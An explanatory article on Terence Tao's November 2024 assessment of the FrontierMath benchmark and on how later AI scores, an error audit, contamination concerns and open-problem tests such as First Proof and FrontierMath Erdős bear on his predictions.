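# Terence Tao on FrontierMath and on measuring AI's mathematical ability

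## What Tao said about FrontierMath in November 2024

Terence Tao is a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who works in harmonic analysis, partial differential equations, combinatorics and number theory. In 2006 he won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He regularly tries out AI models on mathematical problems and publishes his impressions.

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score every AI model in the same way to compare models and track progress. The research institute Epoch AI launched it on 8 November 2024, with funding from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Epoch's announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), presented hundreds of original problems that Epoch had developed with more than 60 mathematicians. Top models already scored above 90% on the older mathematics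 benchmarks, but the best of them scored no more than 2% on FrontierMath. Epoch also published Tao's opinion of some of the problems.

### The problems

Epoch accepted only new and unpublished problems, so that no model could have met the solutions in its training data. It also required answers that a program can check: whole numbers, matrices, or formulas written in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Contributors made these answers large or intricate, so that anyone who skipped the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of guessing right. Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem for errors, ambiguities and shortcuts, and rated its difficulty. A typical problem would take a specialist hours or days. (The reviewers missed a good deal. Epoch estimated at launch that about 1 problem in 20 had an error, but its June 2026 update, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes,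 addressed errors in 42% of them.)

Evan Chen, who helps to grade the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils, explained in his blog post *FrontierMath*, written as vEnhance (2024), that olympiad setters want problems that require a new idea but little calculation and no specialised knowledge. FrontierMath problems also require a new idea, but they call for heavy calculation and specialised knowledge, because an AI model can use a computer and draw on a vast amount of reference text. In Chen's words, "implement an algorithm in code" replaces "write a proof".

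One of the five samples in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems*, the second hardest by Epoch's rating, shows how this works. The solver has to find a degree-19 polynomial p for which the curve p(x) = p(y) breaks into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. For most polynomials, the curve has only two pieces, the line x = y and everything else. The easy candidate, x<sup>19</sup>, fails because its curve breaks into 19 lines. Epoch's solution combines a 1911 theorem of Burnside about permutation groups with a formula that limits how the 19 solutions of p(x) = z can merge as z varies. Together they leave only rescaled versions of the degree-19 Chebyshev polynomial, which turns cos θ into cos 19θ. A few further conditions on the coefficients single out one of these, and the solver submits its value at 19, which is 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179.

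Nobody would guess a 25-digit number, but the checking program compares only that number. A solver who knows that Chebyshev polynomials split in this way can write down the answer without proving that no other polynomial does, and that proof takes up most of Epoch's solution.

Guessing from a pattern is another danger, and the easiest sample problem shows how a good problem can prevent it. The task is to count the solutions of a certain equation, up to scaling, in a number system with 5<sup>18</sup> elements. A short program can count them for systems with 5, 25 and 125 elements, and finds 6, 26 and 126 solutions. The obvious guess is therefore one more than the number of elements, but for 5<sup>18</sup> elements that is 11,718,750 too low. Explaining the difference takes advanced theory, namely the Weil conjectures, which have been proved. Chen thought the organisers were "pretty ruthless"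 in rejecting problems that could be solved by such guesses.

The format also favours some areas of mathematics. Number theory and combinatorics, where numerical answers come naturally, account for about 34% of the problems' subject tags, according to Epoch's technical paper. Heather Macbeth quoted this passage of the paper in Ivan Eric's *FrontierMath, a benchmark* (2024), a discussion thread for users of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. She wanted somebody to collect problems of similar difficulty for which "the proof is the point".

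### The remark

Tao called the problems he saw "extremely challenging". He thought that in the near term they could be solved by "a real domain expert in the area" or, failing that, basically only by "a semi-expert like a graduate student in a related field", perhaps working with "some combination of a modern AI and lots of other algebra packages".

Besiroglu and colleagues state that Tao commented after reviewing "some of the research-level problems". His comment therefore didn't describe the whole benchmark, which included much easier problems. This caused some confusion. In December 2024 Jason Rute, a regular in Eric's thread, pointed out that FrontierMath had three difficulty levels, that about a quarter of the problems were at the lowest, roughly olympiad level, and that the published quotations concerned the highest. He had concluded that the problems were "not quite as difficult" as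 the quotations made them seem. An AI model's score on the full set is therefore a poor test of Tao's remark, because the model could earn many of its points on problems that he never called extremely challenging.

The contributor of each FrontierMath problem had already written down its answer, and a specialist could be expected to reach it within days. According to Tao, the problems are difficult because very few people specialize in the right area, and everyone else, including very good mathematicians, starts with much less of the relevant knowledge.

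Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998 (Epoch's page gives 2006, which is Tao's year), told Epoch that the questions he looked at were not really in his area and looked like "things I had no idea how to solve". He added that they seemed to be "at a different level of difficulty from IMO problems". Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof had recently come close to gold-medal standard on olympiad problems, which Gowers had found very impressive. In his printed remark, however, he doesn't predict how AI would do on the FrontierMath questions. His difficulty with questions outside his area reflects how human mathematicians specialise, and AI models may not specialise in the same way.

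Tao's list does not include AI working alone. AI appears only as a helper to the graduate student, and even there he added a "maybe". If those were basically the only ways to solve the problems, then he did not expect a model to solve them unaided in the near term, although he does not say so in the printed remark or specify how long the near term is. He seems to have been more explicit elsewhere. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported Tao's prediction that problems of the highest launch level, which Epoch now calls Tier 3, would "resist AIs for several years". A mathematician who later wrote problems for the benchmark recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) a general feeling at the launch that FrontierMath would be "safe for years", with scores staying under 5%.

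But Tao also gave the models of 2024 a fair amount of credit in the same remark. He thought that a graduate student from a neighbouring field, with a model and some algebra software, might solve problems that otherwise required a real expert.

It fits what he had found two months earlier, when he tried o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. In a post that Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, Tao compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". With plenty of hints o1 could reach a correct solution, but it did not come up with the key ideas itself. The comparison spread widely, and Tao came to think that people had misread it. He told Matteo Wong of The Atlantic, in an interview that the UCLA Faculty Association reposted as *Tao on AI* (2024), that he had compared o1 to a student only in the role of research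 assistant, handling the tedious steps of a project. He added that a real student learns from correction, whereas o1 would apologise, change course for a while and sometimes return to what it had tried before. According to OpenAI's *Terence Tao*, an account of a conference in March 2026, he had by then come to call current models "ready for primetime".

### Reasons and forecasts

Tao explained his view at greater length when Epoch AI interviewed him, Gowers, Chen and Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, about the future of mathematics. He gave two reasons why research-level work would be hard for AI.

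One was a shortage of material for a model to learn from. In many research areas, Tao said, "you're talking a dozen papers with relevant concepts and information". The hardest of Epoch's public sample problems is an example. The solver has to find, to seven decimal places, the proportion of primes p for which 2 must be multiplied by itself more times than 3 must before the product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. (The official statement adds a technical condition so that the answer does not depend on an unproved generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis.) The contributor knew of only a few papers on questions of this kind, and of none that worked out this proportion.

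Tao's other reason was that AI learned badly from failure. He said models could suggest plausible strategies for a hard problem but "just suck at" the next stage, when an approach has not worked and one has to ask "what lessons do you learn from that failure to adjust your strategy". Epoch attributed this partly to the written record, because mathematicians publish their best proofs of their best theorems and discard the failed attempts from which graduate students learn.

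The interviewees suggested ways around the shortage. Researchers might record mathematicians correcting their own mistakes as they work with AI, or use proof-checking software to generate large amounts of artificial training data, as Google DeepMind had done for AlphaProof. Epoch added a method that none of the four had mentioned, training models by reinforcement learning that rewards successful chains of reasoning. OpenAI had built o1 this way. The omission matters for Tao's argument because, if AI is held back by people not publishing their failures, reinforcement learning addresses the problem directly by letting a model produce its own failures and get feedback on them. Epoch left open whether this would be enough.

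Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do mathematical research unassisted within three to four years. "I don't see that happening," he said, because mathematicians would first need a lot of experience working with AI. Epoch had finished the interviews by the launch, so that period ends between late 2027 and late 2028. He agreed that full automation might be possible within a decade, given investment on the scale of a "Manhattan project". He was much more hopeful about AI as an assistant. He thought that within about five years he might explain a proof to a program and have it help put the proof into a form that a computer can check. He also looked forward to researchers scanning a million statements at a time to see which are true, which would make mathematics partly an experimental science.

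Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake human researchers in "about ten years or so", after ruling it out within the next year and calling it almost certain within a hundred. Epoch described Tao as slightly more sceptical. He may have been, but their estimates don't establish this, because the two men were answering different questions and one person could hold both views. Borcherds gave a single best guess, with a huge margin on either side. Tao gave a period in which he did not expect automation, and then a condition under which it might come within ten years.

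Borcherds and Tao seem to disagree about what will happen to human mathematicians, though both appealed to chess. Borcherds remembered strong players insisting, decades ago, that computers would soon stop improving because there were things about chess they would never understand, but the computers kept improving. He expected mathematics to go the same way, with a short period of collaboration and then a point at which human intervention "just makes it worse". Tao, talking to Wong, observed that chess is thriving, and that a reasonably good player can now try out an idea and have an engine check it 20 moves ahead. He hoped for something similar in mathematics, and he thought that at the frontier "we will always need humans and AI". But the survival of chess is weak support for that, because people keep playing for enjoyment, whether or not they can improve on an engine's moves.

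### How much an expert's judgement can show

Tao was very well placed to judge how hard these problems are for people. He also took part in the project he was reviewing. Epoch thanks him in its technical paper for "contributing several problems", in a passage that a member of Eric's thread copied out. His involvement may have affected his judgment, but Gowers came to much the same view of the problems' difficulty.

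We need a further premise to conclude that a problem only a handful of people alive can solve will also be hard for AI. The premise has to connect what makes the problem hard for people with what would make it hard for a model. Tao's two reasons, the dozen papers and the failure to learn from mistakes, are the premises he offered. They were sensible in 2024, but they are claims about how AI models learn, and Tao's Fields Medal gives him much less authority on that than on number theory. They were also claims about a technology that was changing quickly, as Tao's own revised opinion shows.

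The problems that are hard for people are probably not always the ones that are hard for AI. Chen told Epoch that a person needs years of background study to enter a new area of mathematics. This is a large part of what makes a problem hard for Gowers and easy for the right specialist. A model, however, has the published literature of every area in its training data, and it can also run computations easily. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* quotes a warning from Epoch's technical paper about one problem on which a few simple simulations were enough for an accurate guess, "without any deeper mathematical understanding". Epoch took the low scores at launch as evidence that such guessing failed on nearly all the other problems. Models can also fail at things that people find easy. The mathematician Daniel Litt calls AI's abilities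 in mathematics "jagged", and the title of his interview, Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, suggests that he doesn't expect this to change soon.

Tao's November 2024 remark contains two claims, and one could be wrong even if the other is right. If a model working without human help solves one of the problems he looked at in the near term, then he was wrong about what AI could do in that time. He could still be right that the problem is extremely challenging, since it would be no easier than before for a mathematician from another field.

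## What FrontierMath scores have shown since

Epoch tests models on FrontierMath without human help, so the scores are direct evidence of whether Tao was right to omit AI working alone from his list. How much they show depends on what a model must do to earn a point.

### How a model earns a point

Epoch AI gives the model one problem at a time, with a standard prompt that *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* prints in full. The model can reason in writing and run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each, using SymPy and several other mathematics libraries. It can use up to 1,000,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, but has to submit once it reaches 660,000. It submits a Python function that takes no input and returns the answer. The model earns one point for a right answer and none for a wrong or missing one.

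Models are also instructed to explain their reasoning, but the explanation doesn't affect the score. A model can therefore get credit without a proof, and models have found right answers in ways that the contributors did not intend. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the combinatorialist Jay Pantone judged models' solutions to two of his problems valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts. In another case, described in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the model seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that models may look up mathematical papers, so this was within the rules.

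A model can also get a problem wrong by skipping the proof. One contributor thinks models fail his problem because they make a plausible assumption and never try to prove it. He had to try to prove it when the question came up in his own research, and found that the truth was more subtle.

### The o3 announcement

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3, the successor to o1, had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. When the benchmark launched six weeks earlier, none of the six models tested had passed 2%. A post on X wrongly applied Tao's remark to the whole benchmark, which made the result look even more dramatic. A reader's correction appeared the same day (Birdwatch Archive, 2024).

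The 25% was hard to interpret. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. The smaller o3-mini scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists some possible reasons for the gaps. OpenAI may have let its models compute for longer, or used better software to manage their tools and attempts. It also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

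Even people who knew the benchmark well misjudged what 25% meant. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, expected from that score that o3 would "crush the IMO". *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay from early 2025 by a former IMO silver medallist, describes trying o3-mini on Hungarian school competitions, which ask for proofs. The model did about as well as the country's best eighth-grader, and as far as he knew it could not solve any recent IMO problem. He suspected that many FrontierMath problems needed fewer ideas than their advanced subjects suggested, because it is surprisingly hard to write a creative problem whose answer is a number. Part of the gap may be because he used the ordinary chat version, which reasons for much less time than the version OpenAI tested. But his main point was right for the models of that period, whose scores on numerical answers were a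 poor guide to how well they could prove things.

### Tier 4

By April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the original problems, according to Scientific American, and Glazer turned to a harder set, which became Tier 4. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems. Each contributor spent some weeks on research and condensed the result into a question with a checkable answer, according to QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report by henry. Epoch suggested at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

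Fourteen months later, the best model missed only one problem, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch excludes the two public problems from the scores. Version 2 is the corrected set Epoch released in June 2026.

| Date | Model | Version | Tier 4 score | Problems solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 1 | 6% | 3 of 48 | Wolf |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 13% | 6 of 48 | Epoch AI |
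| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | 31% | 15 of 48 | Epoch AI |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 38% | 18 of 48 | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 88% | 36 of 41 | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 98% | 40 of 41 | OpenAI |

On the easier Tiers 1-3, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% in version 1 of FrontierMath and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in version 2.

Each of Tier 4's 41 problems is worth 2.4 percentage points. henry gives Fable 5 a score of 90.2% and OpenAI gives it 87.8%, a difference of one problem. Astra's lead over Fable 5 is four problems. If the 41 are treated as a random sample of similar problems, Astra's 40 right answers are compatible (at the usual 95% confidence) with a true success rate anywhere from about 87% to almost 100%. OpenAI also reports each model's best result across its settings for how long to reason, which favours lucky runs.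 So Tier 4 can still separate Astra from a weak model, but it can't reliably rank the best ones, and a better model than Astra could solve only one more problem. This is saturation, a word OpenAI itself uses. Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra a score of 3% on *FrontierMath Erdős*, a set of 68 open problems, so saturating Tier 4 doesn't mean that it can solve nearly anything in mathematics.

QbitAI also reported, on 12 September 2026, that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. This is consistent with the 98% because Epoch counts a problem as solved once any model has solved it in any run, and a model can miss a problem in one run that it or another model solves in another. GPT-5 Pro, for example, solved six problems in each of two runs but eight altogether. The total ever solved is therefore higher than a user could expect from a single attempt.

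The last problem was one of Pantone's. He said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was quite close to his own. Other contributors have made similar checks. When GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, and it solved that too. The number theorist Ken Ono reviewed the solution to his problem generally favourably, though he found its written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. These cases are few, and Epoch chose which ones to publish, but they make it unlikely that the high scores come mainly from guessing.

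### The audit of June 2026

At launch, Epoch estimated that 1 problem in 20 was faulty, based on second reviews of a random sample. A year later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* put the known uncorrected errors at 2% but assumed a 10% error rate to be conservative. According to henry, OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch began an audit in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 looked for suspect problems and mathematicians checked them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the audit had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, far more than the earlier estimates.

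Version 2 followed on 12 June. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. These changes affected 42% of all problems and 38% of those in Tier 4, where Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

The early reviewers may have missed so much because checking a problem properly can take as long as solving it. The essay on over-updating gives an example from the public samples, where anybody could look. The problem comparing powers of 2 and 3 had a faulty definition that made it meaningless as written. Its critic says he needed five minutes to notice, but the problem had been public for four months and apparently nobody had reported it. (Its contributor accepted the correction, though he thought "nonsense" too strong, because models had apparently understood what he meant.)

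Errors of this kind mostly lower the scores, because a model that solves a problem correctly gets no point if the official answer is wrong. Epoch found a public problem where several models had correctly answered the question as printed, but the contributor had meant to ask a different one. The audit probably missed some errors. Because models did the first search, they may have overlooked errors that they would make themselves, and these could still give them credit for wrong answers.

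GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score reportedly rose from 35% (17 of 48 problems) in version 1 to 73% (30 of 41) in version 2. Most of the increase could have come from repairing the test, but not all of it. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 corrected problems before and solved them all afterwards, it would have reached only 29, so at least one of the additional solves must have another cause, such as chance variation between runs.

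This is why the scores from the two versions can't be joined into one curve. In the table, the best Tier 4 score rises from 38% to 88% within a few months in 2026. Part of that rise came from greater ability, since Fable 5 did better than GPT-5.5 on the same corrected problems. But GPT-5.5 gained 38 points when Epoch changed the problems, and a single curve would show that gain as progress in AI. Even the version 1 scores are not perfectly comparable with one another, because Epoch increased the token limit tenfold in November 2025.

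### OpenAI's access to the problems

A high score could also come from contamination, meaning that the model's training data included the solutions. Epoch kept the problems secret, but OpenAI had most of them, so contamination was still possible. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems of the original set and has access to the solutions of all but 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the funder, and got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch did not mention OpenAI's access to the problems.

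Many contributors had not known that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and in January 2025 a contractor complained about this in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch had made contributors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email problems, so they had reason to think that no AI company would see their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied, "We own this error", and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Fortune (2025) reported the apology. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that a held-out set would allow an independent check. Glazer wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing that set, and that he personally believed OpenAI's score but Epoch could not yet vouch for it.

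Some commenters wanted the agreement in writing. Others objected that even without training on the problems, OpenAI could test many experimental models on them and keep whatever raised the score. They considered this use more likely, and the agreement didn't cover it.

Epoch has since published scores that allow a partial check for memorisation. For version 1, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions, and Epoch held back the other 20. If OpenAI's models had memorised solutions, they should do better on the 28, but they did worse. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI had and 50% of the others, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%. On Tiers 1-3, OpenAI had all the problems but lacked the solutions to 53. There, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. This gap is consistent with memorisation, and the comparison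 may be fairer than the Tier 4 one, because Besiroglu and colleagues had said that Epoch would choose the withheld solutions at random. But with only 53 problems on one side, a ten-point gap could easily be chance, and Epoch found that none of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant.

Fable 5's score is better evidence because Anthropic did not have OpenAI's access to the benchmark, and its model still solved 88% of Tier 4. OpenAI's access may have raised its own models' scores by a few points, but it can't explain why models now solve most of the benchmark.

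### Did the "near term" remark hold up?

Tao said that basically only an expert, or a semi-expert with help, could solve the research-level problems in the near term. Taken strictly, that may have held for only about three months. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that o3-mini, with a Python tool and no human help, had solved more than 28% of the Tier 3 problems at the first attempt. Tao's "basically" allows for some exceptions, but more than a quarter of the problems is too many. But nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how the company had got this result, and when Epoch tested o3-mini at a lower setting, the model did much worse on Tiers 2 and 3 than on Tier 1.

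If Tao meant that AI alone would not solve most of these problems, his remark held true for longer, but only until June 2026 at the latest, 19 months after the launch. By then Fable 5 was solving 87% of Tiers 1-3 and about the same share of Tier 4, which Epoch had designed to be harder than anything in the original set. The remark may have stopped being true some months earlier, but the errors in version 1 make the exact date impossible to determine. Either way, the prediction that Tier 3 would resist AI for "several years" was wrong.

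The models eventually worked without a semi-expert such as a graduate student. In Epoch's tests, nobody suggests an approach or tells the model that it has gone wrong, though the model still uses the algebra packages that Tao mentioned. A semi-expert could also have judged whether the model's argument was sound, but FrontierMath doesn't require that because Epoch already has the answer.

The record also bears on Tao's two reasons for doubting AI at research level. He thought that a dozen relevant papers would be too little to learn from, but Fable 5 and Astra did very well on problems drawn from specialists' own research, and GPT-5.4 Pro apparently found a useful paper that the specialist had missed. His second reason was that models could not work out from a failed approach what to try next. Glazer, who had the reasoning from o3-mini's high-scoring run, wrote in a comment on *Don’t over-update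 on FrontierMath results* that it was extremely long and that the model did "a pretty good job of catching its own errors". This is some evidence against Tao's second reason, from only a few months after he gave it, but noticing a mistake is easier than working out what to try next.

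## What solved open problems show, and Tao's case for controlled tests

As models came close to solving everything in Tiers 1-4, the natural next step was to try them on unsolved problems. A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that is really open, and if it finds one, it has done something mathematicians wanted done. Adamczewski and Bloom consider the second advantage more fundamental, because success directly measures whether AI can advance a research field.

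Solutions to open problems are harder to grade because there is no known answer to compare them with. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of 50, therefore asks for objects, such as graphs or algorithms, that are hard to find but that a program can check. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so they don't fit this format. Some of the requested objects may not exist, and Epoch estimates that 10-40% of the problems are unsolvable as stated. *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch also sorts the problems by significance, relying on mathematicians' opinions, because open problems range from minor to famous.

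Most of the public evidence, however, has come from announcements, many of them about problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913-1996). Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) called these problems the source of AI's greatest mathematical successes. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists 1,217 of them on his website, of which 652 were open in August 2026.

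### Tao's objections to announced successes

Tao was already criticising such announcements in July 2025, when AI companies reported gold-medal scores at the IMO. OpenAI's experimental model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold. According to Scientific American, it worked for two sessions of 4.5 hours, as the students did, without tools or internet access, and three former medallists graded its proofs. But a member of the Lean community (2025) pointed out on its forum that nobody knew how much computing the model had done in those hours. The Decoder also reported criticism of OpenAI for not disclosing the model's design, training data or costs.

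In an analogy posted on Mastodon, Tao imagined a national team leader who gives students days instead of hours, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, lets the students use reference books and work together, and gives hints when they are stuck. The leader then submits only the best attempt, or quietly withdraws the team if no attempt is good. Students who would not have won bronze under the normal rules might now win gold, though they are no better at mathematics. Tao concluded that people should be wary of comparing AI models with each other, or with human contestants, when the competing teams have chosen their own conditions. He added that he would not comment on self-reported results if the method had not been public before the contest.

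The choice of open problem matters too, since a problem can stay open for decades simply because nobody tries it. In early 2026 Tao saw "cheap wins" among the Erdős problems that AI had solved. Bloom similarly said that many of them were obscure problems that mathematicians had forgotten until his website popularised them, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

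In March 2026 Tao added that AI's success rate on any given problem was low, which is easy to miss if one sees only the solutions. A model that solves one problem in a hundred would still solve six or seven of Bloom's 652, and that many announcements would look impressive. Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose work Adamczewski and Bloom summarise, also found a low success rate when they ran an AI agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public Lean library. The agent settled nine, or 2.5%. These nine statements came from seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously solved four.

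Tao also keeps a wiki page of AI contributions to Erdős problems, which he begins by cautioning that the problems vary enormously in difficulty. A problem listed as open may already have a solution in a paper that nobody has connected with it. A proof may also rely on a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend. Interpretation matters in Problem 741, one of the seven, because part of it depends on what "density" means. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and the statement is still open under a third.

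AI soon had successes that could not fairly be called "cheap wins." In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Bloom counts this and two other AI solutions as a watershed, because the problems were famous and mathematicians had written many papers about them. But a famous solution still doesn't show how often the model fails, an issue Tao took up at the International Congress of Mathematicians (ICM) in July.

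Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the essay version of his lecture, complains that most of the evidence does not come from controlled tests. Reporting is biased, because "successes are announced and failures are not". Companies often leave out how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, and how much human guidance the model received. It is also often unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature (contamination). Adamczewski and Bloom added another shortcoming, that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

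OpenAI's announcement of ten results on 1 August 2026 had several of these faults. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that Noam Brown of OpenAI had acknowledged failures on other major problems, but that the company had not disclosed how many. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then said that the public Claude Fable had reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours, from a generic prompt and without the internet. If so, much of what looked like an advance by one model was already possible with another, which wasn't known because nobody had tried both models on the same problems.

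Tao also offers a way to make claims about AI's ability precise. He writes the general claim with "some" in eight places: at some point, some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of correctness and quality. Each "some" is a blank to fill in. Two people who argue about whether AI "can do research mathematics" may have filled in the blanks differently, and may not disagree at all. Tao's essay is about what mathematics is for, so he leaves the question of capability aside, but first he singles out one test that fills in the blanks.

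### First Proof

That test is First Proof, whose organisers collect research problems that mathematicians have solved in their own work but never posted online. The problems are therefore known to be solvable, and no model can have seen the solutions. In the first round, in February 2026, the companies could still choose their own test conditions. OpenAI itself ran an internal model on all ten problems and presented the resulting proofs in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

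For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, using models that were public on 28 May. Thirty expert referees judged the 39 submissions without knowing who had produced them, with two or three referees for each. Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing grade, meaning the solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The best system alone got six or seven right, according to Howlett (2026) in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, so counting a problem as solved if any of the four systems solved it did not much overstate what the best one could do.

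In a third round in October, each system had 24 hours to work on ten new problems without human input. First Proof (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven problems for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, a program that calls Astra many times to split up problems and check the work, solved nine for $1,888. The two extra solutions cost about $930 each, compared with about $5 each for Astra's seven. Tao's complaint about undisclosed costs matters because a company that announced only "nine out of ten" would leave out most of what a mathematician with a limited budget needs to know.

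ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two fewer problems in the second round. The increase since then may be progress, but the problems were different, and ten is a small sample. A score of nine out of ten is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 56%. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, made major errors in all its submissions, and chance is a poor explanation for a result that bad.

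The referees also judged the solutions' citations of earlier work and found them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. Inadequate citations make contamination harder to assess, because a reader can't easily see which ideas came from earlier work.

First Proof is a good test of whether AI can prove something new to it. It is less informative about the hardest research, since a mathematician had already found each proof, and in the third round none needed more than 12 pages.

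### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom cite Tao's objections as the reason for FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom chose 68 conjectures he considered the most difficult and interesting of the open Erdős problems. A human solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal. He selected them before Epoch ran the models, so nobody could quietly drop the failures.

A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A program checks that the model has proved exactly the required statement, without adding assumptions or changing definitions.

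GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. Two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, also solved none.

One of Astra's solutions, to problem 126, concerns the number of primes that divide at least one sum of two different numbers from a set of n whole numbers. Astra proved that, whatever the set, this count must grow faster than log n. The other, to problem 74, concerns infinite networks that are almost two-colourable. In every piece of such a network with n points, deleting at most f(n) links makes it possible to colour the points with two colours so that linked points always differ. Here f(n) grows without limit but may grow very slowly. Erdős and his co-authors suspected that, however slowly f grows, some such network would still need infinitely many colours. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours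 always suffice if f grows slowly enough.

Two out of 68 is a success rate of 2.9%. At $300 for each of the 66 failures, plus $218 and $247 for the two solutions, the total cost would be $20,265, or about $10,000 per solution. The success rate and the cost per solution are both very uncertain. If the 68 are treated as a random sample of such problems, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.4% to 10%, and a solution could cost from about $3,000 to more than $70,000.

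The scores alone don't show that Astra is better than the other four models, because a model with a true success rate of 3% would solve none of the 68 problems about one time in eight. Epoch's repeated attempts are stronger evidence. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, so it reliably solves two problems that the other models failed to solve.

With larger budgets and different set-ups, Astra also solved three more problems. One was problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". Suppose that n whole numbers, none larger than N, have the property that no two different selections from them have the same sum. Erdős conjectured that N must then be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>n</sup>. Astra showed that the fraction can be as small as one likes. (It first did so during the benchmark run, but Epoch had underestimated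 the model's prices, and at the correct price the solution cost $405, so it didn't count.)

Epoch spent over $220,000 on all these attempts, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Another 56 problems remained unsolved after 172 completed attempts. Tao objects to reporting successes without the failures. Here, a press release could truthfully have announced that AI had solved five major Erdős problems, including one open for 95 years, without mentioning the 172 failed attempts.

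The benchmark may also underestimate what models can do, because a correct proof gets no credit until it is written in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it depended on a deep theorem that was not yet in the Lean library.

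By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems (25%) had solutions, according to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark. That figure counts every solution by anyone, at any cost, with or without AI, so it isn't any model's score. OpenAI published many of the solutions in one large release.

### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers by an internal model and organised them into 372 groups of results. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

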